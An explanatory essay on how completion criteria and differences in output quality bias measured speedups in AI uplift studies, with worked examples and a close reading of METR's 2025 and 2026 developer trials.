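# Holding output quality fixed when timing AI-assisted research tasks

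## What a speedup study times

An uplift study is an experiment that estimates how much access to AI changes people's performance on assigned tasks. In AI research, much of this work is software work, such as repairing a training script, building an evaluation, or running an analysis. Participants do some tasks with AI tools allowed and others with them disallowed, and the experimenters record how long each task takes. These two conditions are called the arms of the study. The main result is usually the speedup, which is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. For example, a task that takes two hours without AI and one hour with it has a speedup of 2x.

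Multiples like this now serve as warning signs that AI research is being automated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has such a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the current pace at about double, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That figure describes the whole company. Computing power also drives progress, so Cotra estimates, very tentatively, that individual researchers must be working about ten times faster to produce it. Uplift studies try to measure individual speedups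 directly.

Speedup studies randomly assign which work is done with AI. People use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, so if they choose for themselves, they give it the boilerplate and fix the hard bugs on their own. Simply comparing the two kinds of work then makes AI look faster than it is, because boilerplate is easier. Random assignment prevents this. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) randomized people. It gave 95 freelance programmers the same job and let 45 of them use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomized tasks instead, in a METR trial where AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Because nobody can do the same task twice from a fresh start, both designs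 compare averages over different people or different tasks, and they need enough of them for chance differences to even out.

### One task, from start to merge

Suppose a team is training a language model and the training program keeps crashing. The program saves its state every hour so that it can resume from the last save. An engineer notices that each restart goes back to the beginning of the training data, so the model sees some text twice. She files an issue (an entry in the project's list of open jobs) asking that training continue with the next unread batch after a restart.

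She reproduces the fault on a toy model and changes the program so that every save also records the position in the data. Then she writes an automatic correctness test that trains the toy model for 100 steps in one go, trains it again with a forced restart at step 50, and checks that the batches come in the same order both times. The test passes after 60 minutes of work.

She tidies up, bundles her edits into a commit (a labelled, reversible unit), and at 80 minutes opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review. A colleague reads it and tries it on a save file from last week. That file has no position in it, and the program crashes. The engineer spends another 25 minutes fixing this. The colleague approves the new version and merges it into the main copy of the code, which the whole team uses. Some weeks later the team may give the main copy a version number and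 publish it as a release.

A speedup study has to choose its completion criterion in advance. This is the rule for when a task is finished and the clock stops. The same task can take 60 minutes if the clock stops at a passing test, 80 if it stops at a pull request and 105 if it stops at a merge.

### From minutes to a multiple

Many papers report the percentage of time saved instead of the speedup. If AI saves a fraction *p* of the time, then

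speedup = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Saving 21% of the time is a speedup of 1.27x, 50% is 2x, 80% is 5x and 90% is 10x, so when the saving is large, a small change in it changes the speedup a lot. In the Copilot trial, the programmers with AI who finished took 71.17 minutes on average and those without took 160.89, which is 55.8% less time, or a speedup of 2.26x. Peng and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% for the saving, which corresponds to speedups of about 1.3x to 9.1x.

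The word "faster" is also ambiguous. A car at double speed is 100% faster and takes 50% less time, but the trial's "55.8% faster" means 55.8% less time. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that using "speedup" for a percentage change in time is a mild abuse of language. As a ratio of time without AI to time with it, their 19% increase in time is a speedup of 0.84x.

Researchers usually analyse the logarithms of the times, partly because averaging raw speedups can show a gain where there is none. If AI halves the time on one task and doubles it on another, the speedups are 2x and 0.5x, which average 1.25x even though the two effects cancel. Their logarithms, +0.69 and −0.69, average to zero, which translates back to 1x. Times are also skewed, so a single ten-hour task can outweigh a dozen short ones in an ordinary average, and taking logarithms reduces its influence.

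The equation that Becker and colleagues fitted is typical:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed its use and 0 if not. The number e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without it, so the speedup is e^−β, and a β of −0.69 means a 2x speedup. The forecast is the developer's own guess, before the toss, of how long the task would take without AI. Including it adjusts for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. This adjustment can matter a lot. The tasks in the study's AI arm happened to be somewhat longer, and the raw averages showed a 34% increase in time, while the equation gave 19%.

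Analyzing the logarithms of task times estimates the speedup on a typical task, not the change in total time. Suppose four tasks take an hour each without AI. With AI, three take 30 minutes each and the fourth goes wrong and takes four hours. The log analysis gives a speedup of 1.19x, even though the total time rose from 240 minutes to 330. The log analysis and the comparison of totals agree only if the times scatter around their typical value in the same way with and without AI, and an unreliable tool is likely to change that scatter.

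### Set tasks and output counts

Many studies of AI and productivity count what people produce instead of timing their work. Becker and colleagues tabulated six earlier studies of AI coding tools and separated those that fixed their outcome measure in advance from those that did not. The Copilot trial, a company trial by Elise Paradis and colleagues, and a study by Thomas Weber and colleagues had fixed measures. The other three counted output: *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment by Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues, and a study of open-source projects by Doron Yeverechyahu and colleagues.

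| Study | What it measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time on a set task | 56% less (2.26x) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time on a set task | 21% less (1.27x) |
| Weber and colleagues | Rate of meeting set requirements | 65% higher (1.65x) |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests | 26% more |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Lines of code | 55% more |
| Yeverechyahu and colleagues | Commits | 37% more |

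These figures are out of date. Five of the six studies tested models weaker than GPT-4, and Paradis and colleagues did not report which model they used. The table still shows why units matter. The Copilot speedup is larger than Weber's, even though the original gives them as "56% faster" and "65% faster", because the Copilot figure is a cut in time and Weber's is a rise in the rate of work.

The counting studies are careful. Cui and colleagues pooled three randomized experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Even so, the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the result is consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 6% to 46%. A count can also rise without the developer getting more done. As Becker and colleagues point out, AI can lead a developer to write wordier code that does the same thing, or to split one pull request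 into several smaller ones. The engineer's restart fix might be 40 lines in one pull request or 120 lines in three, and the training program would restart equally well.

How much the choice of count matters became clear in 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is written, as they took up three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The developers chose for themselves when to adopt, so there was no coin toss. The researchers instead matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations went with these changes:

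| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The people and tools are the same in every row, but someone could make the effect look impressive by reporting the 17.3x or modest by reporting that coding activity rose by 180% and software releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers generally found more new apps but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months.

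Demirer and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to bottlenecks, since somebody still has to review the code and decide what to ship. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human attention. If a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, their formula implies that doubling the code raises that output by only 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. On this account, the extra code may achieve little even where it isn't padding. The study provides little evidence on whether the code was any good, because it measures quality only indirectly, through things like ratings and downloads.

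Companies face the same problem with their own figures. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that the eightfold rise implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers. The true uplift may be well above 2x, but if an eightfold rise in merged code supports only a claim of "more than 2x", the amount of code merged is clearly not a measure of speedup.

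Timing a set task avoids this problem. The experimenters write the task down before random assignment, so there is one task with one time, and nobody gains by splitting or padding the work. The task can also be real work. The Copilot trial used a toy web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of what the model saw in training, but Becker and colleagues had developers list real jobs from their own projects and randomized those.

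The design doesn't fix the quality of the finished work. Suppose a second engineer does the restart job with AI and has a passing test after 30 minutes, compared with 60 for the first engineer. The first engineer happened to think of making her version also work when eight machines share the reading of the data. The second engineer's version can't do this, but the test doesn't catch the difference because it runs on one machine. A study that stops timing at the passing test will record a 2x speedup, and its data won't show that the two pieces of work differ.

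The Copilot trial has the same gap. The clock stopped when a submission passed twelve tests that the programmers could see, and pay ranged from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150, so programmers in both arms had a financial incentive to stop as soon as all twelve tests passed. Peng and colleagues say they did not examine code quality. They note that AI could raise it by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or lower it if the programmer becomes less attentive.

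The 2.26x figure is an observed speedup, the ratio of the recorded times regardless of output quality. Most readers want the fixed-quality speedup, the ratio of the times needed to bring the same task to the same quality. Random assignment determines who gets to use AI, but each person still decides when the work is good enough.

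## How a quality difference becomes a false speedup

To learn how much of the 2x speedup on the restart job is real, someone would have to keep timing the engineer with AI until her version also worked on eight machines.

Let T₀(q) be the time it takes to bring a task to quality q without AI, and T₁(q) the time with AI. Let q₀ and q₁ be the qualities at which people in the two arms actually stop. The study then reports

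observed speedup = T₀(q₀) / T₁(q₁)

Multiplying and dividing by T₁(q₀), the time people with AI would have needed to match the other arm, gives

observed speedup = [T₀(q₀) / T₁(q₀)] × [T₁(q₀) / T₁(q₁)]

The left bracket is the fixed-quality speedup and the right bracket is the bias. The bias is 1 if both arms stop at the same quality. It is above 1 if the AI arm stops at a lower quality, because reaching q₀ would have taken longer than the recorded time, and below 1 if the AI arm stops at a higher one. When the arms stop at different qualities, the study has no record of T₁(q₀), because nobody with AI stopped at q₀.

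Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. A developer using AI stops after 60 minutes with a weaker draft, which would take another 26 minutes to bring up to the unassisted standard. The measured speedup is 100/60, or 1.67x, but the fixed-quality speedup is 100/86, or 1.16x. The bias is the ratio of the two, 86/60, or 1.43. The measured time saving is 40 minutes, but the saving at equal quality is only 14 minutes.

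A gap of 26 minutes is plausible. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked alone on 18 real issues from two open-source projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its drafts by hand and estimated that those that passed the projects' own tests still needed 26 minutes of human work, on average, before a project could merge them. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the jobs from scratch. Only four drafts passed, METR calls the estimates very rough, and the model dates from early 2025, so the figure mainly indicates how large the gap can get.

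Now suppose that both arms take 100 minutes, but the developer with AI spends 20 of them on extra tests and documentation that the unassisted developer never writes. The study reports a speedup of 1.0x, so AI appears to save no time. The work without the extras took 80 minutes, so the fixed-quality speedup is 1.25x and the bias is 0.8. The extras may be valuable, but a study that only records time doesn't measure their value.

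| | AI arm stops short | AI arm adds extras |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 100 min | 100 min |
| Recorded time with AI | 60 min | 100 min |
| Time with AI to the same quality | 86 min | 80 min |
| Observed speedup | 1.67x | 1.0x |
| Fixed-quality speedup | 1.16x | 1.25x |
| Bias | 1.43 | 0.8 |

The observed speedups put these two tools in the wrong order. The one that looks useless is the better one.

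The two brackets add in logarithms, so an analysis of log times estimates the fixed-quality speedup plus the average bias. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of that sum more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Adjusting for a forecast of how long each task will take doesn't remove it either, because the developer makes the forecast before starting and the bias comes from the quality at which the developer stops.

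### Crossing a 2x line

Suppose a company has promised to take precautions once an uplift study shows a speedup of 2x. If the AI arm stops short by as much as in the first example, a tool with a fixed-quality speedup of 1.5x will measure as 2.15x, and the company will take precautions before the tool has reached the threshold. If the AI arm adds extras as in the second example, a tool with a fixed-quality speedup of 2.4x will measure as 1.92x, and the company won't take precautions even though the tool has passed the threshold. With biases of this size, a measured speedup of 2x could correspond to a fixed-quality speedup anywhere from 1.4x to 2.5x.

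The problem can get worse as the tools get faster. If the AI arm leaves *r* minutes of work undone, the bias is 1 + *r*/T₁(q₁), so the same amount of missing work matters more when the recorded time is short. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and the AI arm skips ten minutes of work. If the recorded time with AI is 60 minutes, the skipped work raises the measured speedup from 1.43x to 1.67x, and if the recorded time is ten minutes, it raises it from 5x to 10x. Better tools may also leave less undone, and if the missing minutes shrink in proportion to the recorded ones, the bias stays the same. But researchers can't assume this, and a few minutes of skipped work can produce the very large speedups that would worry people most.

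### Why people stop at different points

AI saves time partly by letting people accept code without understanding it, which is hard to do when writing it by hand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one small piece of Java with a chatbot and another without. The experimenters ran their own tests on each submission and sent it back if it failed. Working without the chatbot took 91% longer, so the chatbot gave a 1.91x speedup. The experimenters then planted four bugs in each piece and asked the person who had submitted it to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written themselves but 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot, and they were slower at finding bugs in the chatbot code.

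Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants verified the two pieces of code, so they don't appear to have spent any of the saved time on extra checking. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The bug hunt took only half a minute longer on the chatbot code, compared with a saving of about ten minutes. But each task was a single method, and a poor understanding of a large training codebase could add much more time.

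People also stop early because the output looks finished. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people obscure questions about films, chosen because the AI model got them wrong, and always let them decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while people's confidence in their answers more than doubled. Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one made people consult the AI slightly less and raised their accuracy to 17%, but they still hardly ever declined.

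The experiments show that having an answer on the screen changes when people feel they know enough. A developer makes a similar judgment when deciding whether a draft is finished, and financial incentives may only partly correct it. However, the experiments used film trivia, which is very different from programming, and the questions were chosen to make the AI fail, so the results can't show how often people wrongly trust AI in ordinary use.

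Extra work that AI makes quick can have the opposite effect, making the speedup look smaller. A developer who would never spend half an hour documenting a small fix may ask for documentation if it takes two minutes to generate and five to read, and those seven minutes count toward the task's time. Some developers in METR's second trial said their finished work differed between the arms in code quality or in how many tests and how much documentation they chose to write. METR (2026) judged this a smaller problem than developers keeping their most AI-friendly tasks out of the trial.

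A study can't assume the direction of the bias. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies and found reports of both better and worse code, depending on things like the prompt, the task and the developer's expertise.

There is also a hint that people have a standard in mind and use any further help to finish sooner. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that, on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own and saved users more time, but the grades for users' work stayed flat. Perhaps people stopped once the work seemed good enough, or perhaps their edits spoiled the better drafts. If grades are this steady, comparing a strong model with a weak one is less prone to quality bias than comparing AI with no AI.

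### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Psychologists have had this problem for more than a century. They time people on simple choices to learn about ability, but people can go faster if they accept more mistakes. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstrations to 1899, for the speed of movements, and to 1911, when Vivian Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied with the time they took.

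In most current models of the speed-accuracy trade-off, a person gathers evidence bit by bit and answers once the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. Ability determines how fast the evidence builds up. A less cautious person sets a lower threshold, which gives faster answers but more errors. Average response time therefore depends on both ability and caution, and the usual instruction to be both fast and accurate leaves each person to decide how cautious to be.

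Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, simulated experiments comparing two groups of equal ability, one less cautious than the other, and ran 10,000 simulations for each sample size. A standard statistical test on the response times should wrongly find a difference in ability about 5% of the time, but this rate approached 100% as the groups got larger. When one group was abler and also more cautious, response times became worse at detecting the real difference in ability. Fitting a model to speed and accuracy together avoided the false findings.

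This has happened with real people too. Stafford and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic participants seemed worse at a perceptual judgment, until an analysis of both speed and accuracy showed they were equally good but more cautious.

Stafford and colleagues did not simulate experiments in which the same people work under both conditions, because systematic differences in caution seem less likely there. METR's developer trials use this design, which protects them against one arm happening to contain more careful people. It offers little protection if the same person is less careful on tasks done with AI than on tasks done without it because AI makes them so.

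The classic remedy is to take the choice of threshold away from the participant. Experimenters set deadlines, or pay for speed in some rounds and accuracy in others, and plot accuracy against time over the whole range. Heitz describes an experiment with Randall Engle that compared people with high and low working memory capacity on a task of picking out the middle letter in a row. On the hard version, both groups did no better than chance under the tightest deadlines, and both seemed to reach the same accuracy given enough time. They differed only at intermediate deadlines, where the high-capacity group improved faster. Comparing them at a single deadline could have shown a clear difference or none, depending on the deadline.

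### Why the last part costs most

Researchers often fit these accuracy curves with a formula in which quality climbs quickly and then flattens out. In its simplest form, with quality running from 0 to 1,

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ), so T(q) = −τ × ln(1 − q)

where τ sets the pace. Reaching 50% takes 0.69τ, reaching 90% takes 2.3τ and reaching 95% takes 3.0τ. The last of those steps, from 90% to 95%, takes as long as getting from nothing to 50%.

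Suppose AI halves τ, so the fixed-quality speedup is 2x at every quality level. If people without AI stop at 95% and people with AI stop at 90%, the observed speedup is 2.6x. If they stop at 55% and 50%, it is 2.3x. A grader could easily miss a five-point difference, and those five points take longer to gain near the top of the curve.

Nobody has shown that research software follows this curve, but there are reasons to expect something like it. Easy bugs get fixed first, and a project merges a change only when nothing important is wrong with it, so one remaining fault can delay otherwise finished work. All 15 drafts that METR reviewed by hand had at least three of five kinds of fault, including inadequate tests and missing documentation. Each fault might be quick to fix, but someone still has to spend the time to fix all of them.

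Experts also disagree about where the top of the curve is. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They rated these changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, but approved only 68% of them. METR attributes this partly to subjectivity in the last stretch before acceptance. Two competent people can therefore spend very different amounts of time on a task and both sincerely believe they have met the standard.

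### The speedup depends on the quality chosen

Even when the outputs with and without AI are equal in quality, a task's speedup depends on how finished the output has to be. Say a working prototype takes 60 minutes without AI and 20 with it, a 3x speedup. Turning the prototype into something the team can release takes another 300 minutes without AI and 280 with it. The total is then 360 minutes without AI and 300 with it, a 1.2x speedup.

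The same thing happens in the first worked example, where the comparison used the higher standard and gave a speedup of 1.16x. If the unassisted developer took 75 minutes to produce a draft as weak as the AI-assisted one, the speedup at that lower standard is 75/60, or 1.25x. A study that reports a fixed-quality speedup therefore has to state the quality standard it used.

The speedup doesn't have to fall as the standard rises. A tool that is poor at design but quick at tests and documentation will show a smaller speedup on the prototype than on the release. The early-2025 agents that METR examined were stronger on core functionality than on everything else a maintainer wants, so it was natural to expect their speedup to fall.

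In AI research, the quality an output needs depends on how it will be used. A script that plots one experiment and is then thrown away only has to be correct, so the speedup to a prototype is probably the relevant number. A change to a training program that a hundred people depend on is closer to a release. The two projects in METR's review of agent drafts are large and mature, with strict rules on testing, formatting and documentation, and METR notes that many software projects require less. This difference in standards may partly explain why the Copilot trial, which defined success as passing twelve tests, found a 2.26x speedup, while METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down on their own projects. The people, tasks and AI tools also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to quality.

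### Quality has several dimensions

So far q has been a single number, which is a simplification. The quality of research software includes its correctness, tests, readability and documentation, as well as the validity of any scientific result it produces. Validity probably matters most for research, but a test suite is unlikely to catch an invalid result. For example, an evaluation script may be easy to read, run without errors and pass every test, yet report a meaningless score because the model saw the questions during training.

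These dimensions don't improve together. In METR's review of agent drafts, formatting faults appeared in 75% of the drafts that passed the projects' tests and 73% of those that failed, but only four drafts passed, so the comparison is weak. The maintainers' reviews show the same thing on a larger scale. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, METR found a big improvement in test results but hardly any rise in the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because many changes moved from failing the automatic tests to failing only on code quality.

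Workers can produce better code while understanding it less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. They compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

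All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern. Students with AI took 5.9 minutes on one task, against 11.4 without it, and scored higher on the coding assessment overall. Yet 41% of them could not later recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. Whether this counts as a difference in quality depends on who has to maintain the code. If its author does, they still have to learn how it works.

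The equation for the bias still holds if q is a list of minimum standards, one for each dimension, and T₁(q₀) is the time needed to meet all of them. Suppose the developer with AI takes 60 minutes, spends ten of them on documentation that the other arm doesn't have, and leaves a bug that would take 20 minutes to find and fix. Matching the other arm's quality would have taken 60 − 10 + 20 = 70 minutes. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the fixed-quality speedup is then 1.43x, while the study reports 1.67x. If the bug had needed only ten minutes, the two errors would have cancelled and the reported speedup would have been correct by chance. Averaging the quality scores could also make the two versions look equally good, even though the AI-assisted version has better documentation but a bug that the other version doesn't have.

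## Completion criteria

The engineer took 60 minutes on the restart job if timing ends when a test passes, and 105 minutes if it ends at the merge. Either rule can be fair if people working with and without AI have to meet the same standard. The common rules differ mostly in how easily someone in a hurry can satisfy them.

### Four ways to stop the clock

The loosest rule lets participants stop when they are satisfied. It takes no extra work to run, and it covers qualities nobody knows how to test for, such as whether the code will make sense to the next reader. But a participant's standard can change from one task to the next, and if an AI draft looks finished sooner, the standard will differ between the AI and non-AI arms. Participants under time pressure can also stop early by declaring the task done.

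Requiring a set of tests to pass is firmer, because the code in both arms then has to behave the same way on every case the tests run, but the tests don't constrain anything else. In the restart job, for example, a hurried engineer could skip saving the position in the data and have the program start from the first batch after a crash, discarding batches until it reaches the right one. On the toy model, which restarts at step 50, this takes a moment and the test passes. Three weeks into a real training run, recovering from each crash this way would take hours.

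If the clock stops when a reviewer accepts the code, the standard includes design and readability, but it depends on the reviewer's judgment and patience. Participants can meet this rule with the least effort by handing over a rough draft and letting the reviewer find the faults. The time the reviewer spends on this isn't counted, though the participant's would have been. AI can produce rough drafts very quickly, so some of the recorded saving may just be work that moved from the participant to the untimed reviewer. A study can check for this by timing the reviewers as well.

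If a task ends only when the change is merged, the change has to fit with whatever other people have merged in the meantime and satisfy a team that will live with it. But teams also merge changes to meet release deadlines, and a participant with the right permissions can merge her own work. She can also merge without the tests and open a new issue for them, which puts that work outside the timed task. Becker and colleagues note that some open-source projects merge changes without any review. On those projects, a merge only shows that the developer was satisfied.

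All four rules set only a minimum. A developer who uses AI to add a page of documentation and a dozen tests still meets them, and the time spent on those additions counts toward the measured total. A stricter rule therefore protects against a false speedup from unfinished work, but not against a false slowdown from extra work.

### METR's 2025 trial

The trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down combined several of these rules. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

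Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, split the long ones into pieces of about two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

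One task came from stdlib, a library for numerical computing in JavaScript. A function that splits text into sentences was treating each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After the coin toss assigned the task to the no-AI condition, the developer spent 24 minutes on the fix and no more time on it after review.

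Participants worked until they were satisfied and then submitted a pull request. Another developer usually reviewed it, and the participant made any requested changes and merged it. Participants reported their time in two parts, before and after the first review, which together had to cover all the work needed to make the change "mergable into the codebase". Only active work counted, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. The main analysis used the sum of the two parts, so participants couldn't look fast by submitting a sloppy draft and repairing it later.

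This standard was demanding because the projects had strict rules for contributions, and Becker and colleagues say that merged changes rarely contained mistakes. All the developers said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and they had good reason to, since they would have to maintain the code afterwards. They earned $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues considered bonuses for finished tasks but worried that people would lower their standards or split their tasks into smaller ones. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but it also gives people no reason to stop polishing. Since both arms were paid the same way, this would distort the comparison only if AI made polishing more tempting.

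Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (a speedup of 0.72x to 0.98x). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Bad timekeeping doesn't seem to explain the result. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports.

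Meeting the quality bar took the developers time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions Cursor generated, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. In recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the working time. If a looser completion criterion had let developers skip all of that work, a task that took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without would have taken about 108 with AI. AI would still have slowed the developers down, but by 8% instead of 19%.

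Burckhardt, who took part in the trial, describes in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* where the rest of the time may have gone. Agents often completed the first 80% of a task easily, including the core function and a set of tests. The remaining 20% included handling odd edge cases, following the project's unwritten conventions and reusing existing functions. A study that stopped timing when the tests passed would have missed much of this work.

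The 19% slowdown comes from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, so it is weak evidence of what AI does for researchers in late 2026. The design is still worth studying because Becker and colleagues documented it so fully, including the part that their completion criterion didn't control.

### What defining tasks in advance leaves open

Because the developers wrote their tasks down before the coin toss, they gained nothing by splitting or padding the work. But a task description leaves much of the scope open. On the exclamation mark fix, one developer might handle the repeated punctuation marks in the bug report and stop. Another might also handle ellipses, write tests for six languages and rewrite the documentation page. Both have done the task, and a reviewer might merge either version. If developers do more of this extra work when they have AI, the trial will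 make AI look slower than it is.

Becker and colleagues looked for this kind of scope creep in several ways, including counting lines of code. Developers wrote 47% more lines with AI for each hour they had forecast the task would take without it. Dividing by the forecast adjusts for the somewhat longer tasks in the AI arm. This is weak evidence that AI changed the amount of code, because the p-value was 0.16. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

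The 47% increase in code is even weaker evidence about scope. AI code can be wordier without doing more, and programs generate some files automatically, so 47% more code may not mean 47% more work. If it did, the 119 minutes spent with AI would correspond to 81 minutes at the original scope, and AI would have produced a speedup of 1.24x. But much less extra work would be enough to change the trial's conclusion. If the developer spent 19 of the 119 minutes on things they would otherwise have skipped, AI made no difference to speed. Line counts can't show whether developers did this extra work.

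The developers disagreed about whether AI expanded the scope of their work. One said that he knew how changes should be made and so "the scope is not variable". Another said that without AI he probably wouldn't have "gone so ham on nailing the correct Python tooling", and a third described making tedious changes with AI that might not have been worth making by hand. These comments show that scope creep happened to some developers, but not how much time it took. The interviewers' outline also included a leading question about whether AI "pushed you to go bigger". The developers believed AI had reduced the time they spent by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so their accounts of what they would have done without it also deserve some caution.

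Developers who reported scope creep were slowed down less than those who did not. Becker and colleagues count this as evidence that scope creep did not cause the slowdown, since extra work should take extra time. But this compares different developers, and AI may have helped some of them more than others.

Suppose two developers each need 100 minutes for a task without AI. With AI, the first finishes the same work in 80 minutes, then spends the 20 minutes he saved on extra tests and reports scope creep. The second takes 120 minutes and adds nothing. The developer who reported scope creep shows no slowdown, and the other shows a 20% slowdown. This matches the pattern in the trial, yet scope creep has completely hidden the first developer's 1.25x speedup. The example is plausible because the developers AI helps most have the most time to spare for extras.

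Becker and colleagues list scope creep among the factors whose effect is unclear, and the evidence supports little more than that. Better evidence would have required someone to list what each task needed before it was randomly assigned. Someone could then have marked any extra work in the finished changes and used the screen recordings to see how long it took.

Extras may also be worth less than the work they accompany. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, the median reported change was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of respondents' work. METR had expected speed to rise more than value, and it gives reasons to doubt the size of both numbers. One likely explanation is that people use AI to do things they previously skipped because they weren't worth the time.

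### The February 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex that do much more of the work themselves. The trial kept the basic design, in which developers choose their tasks before randomization, and grew to 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup |
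|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% to 39% more | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, 10 of the same developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both new intervals are consistent with no effect. METR called the data an unreliable signal and thought the true speedup was probably higher. It worried more about the selection of developers and tasks than about the quality differences that some developers reported between the arms.

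Its reasons are fairly convincing. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Some people were also less likely to finish tasks after the coin toss ruled AI out, and one finished none of them.

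These choices remove the people and tasks that AI helps most, so they lower the estimate, and will lower it more as the tools improve. The reported quality differences could push it either way. METR doesn't give a size for either problem, but simple arithmetic supports its ranking. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on each of nine tasks and cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to two. An analysis of log times on all ten gives a saving of 23%, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the measured saving falls to 4%. Scope creep would hide as much only if developers spent about a fifth of their time with AI on extras, on every task.

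Some evidence suggests that selection mattered less than this. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the public data and found that AI saved 6% of the time overall. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest, though TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger. A deliberately generous allowance for missing developers and tasks raised the overall saving to only 20%. But that estimate assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most AI-friendly ones in the data, and a job that AI cuts from 20 hours to two may not.

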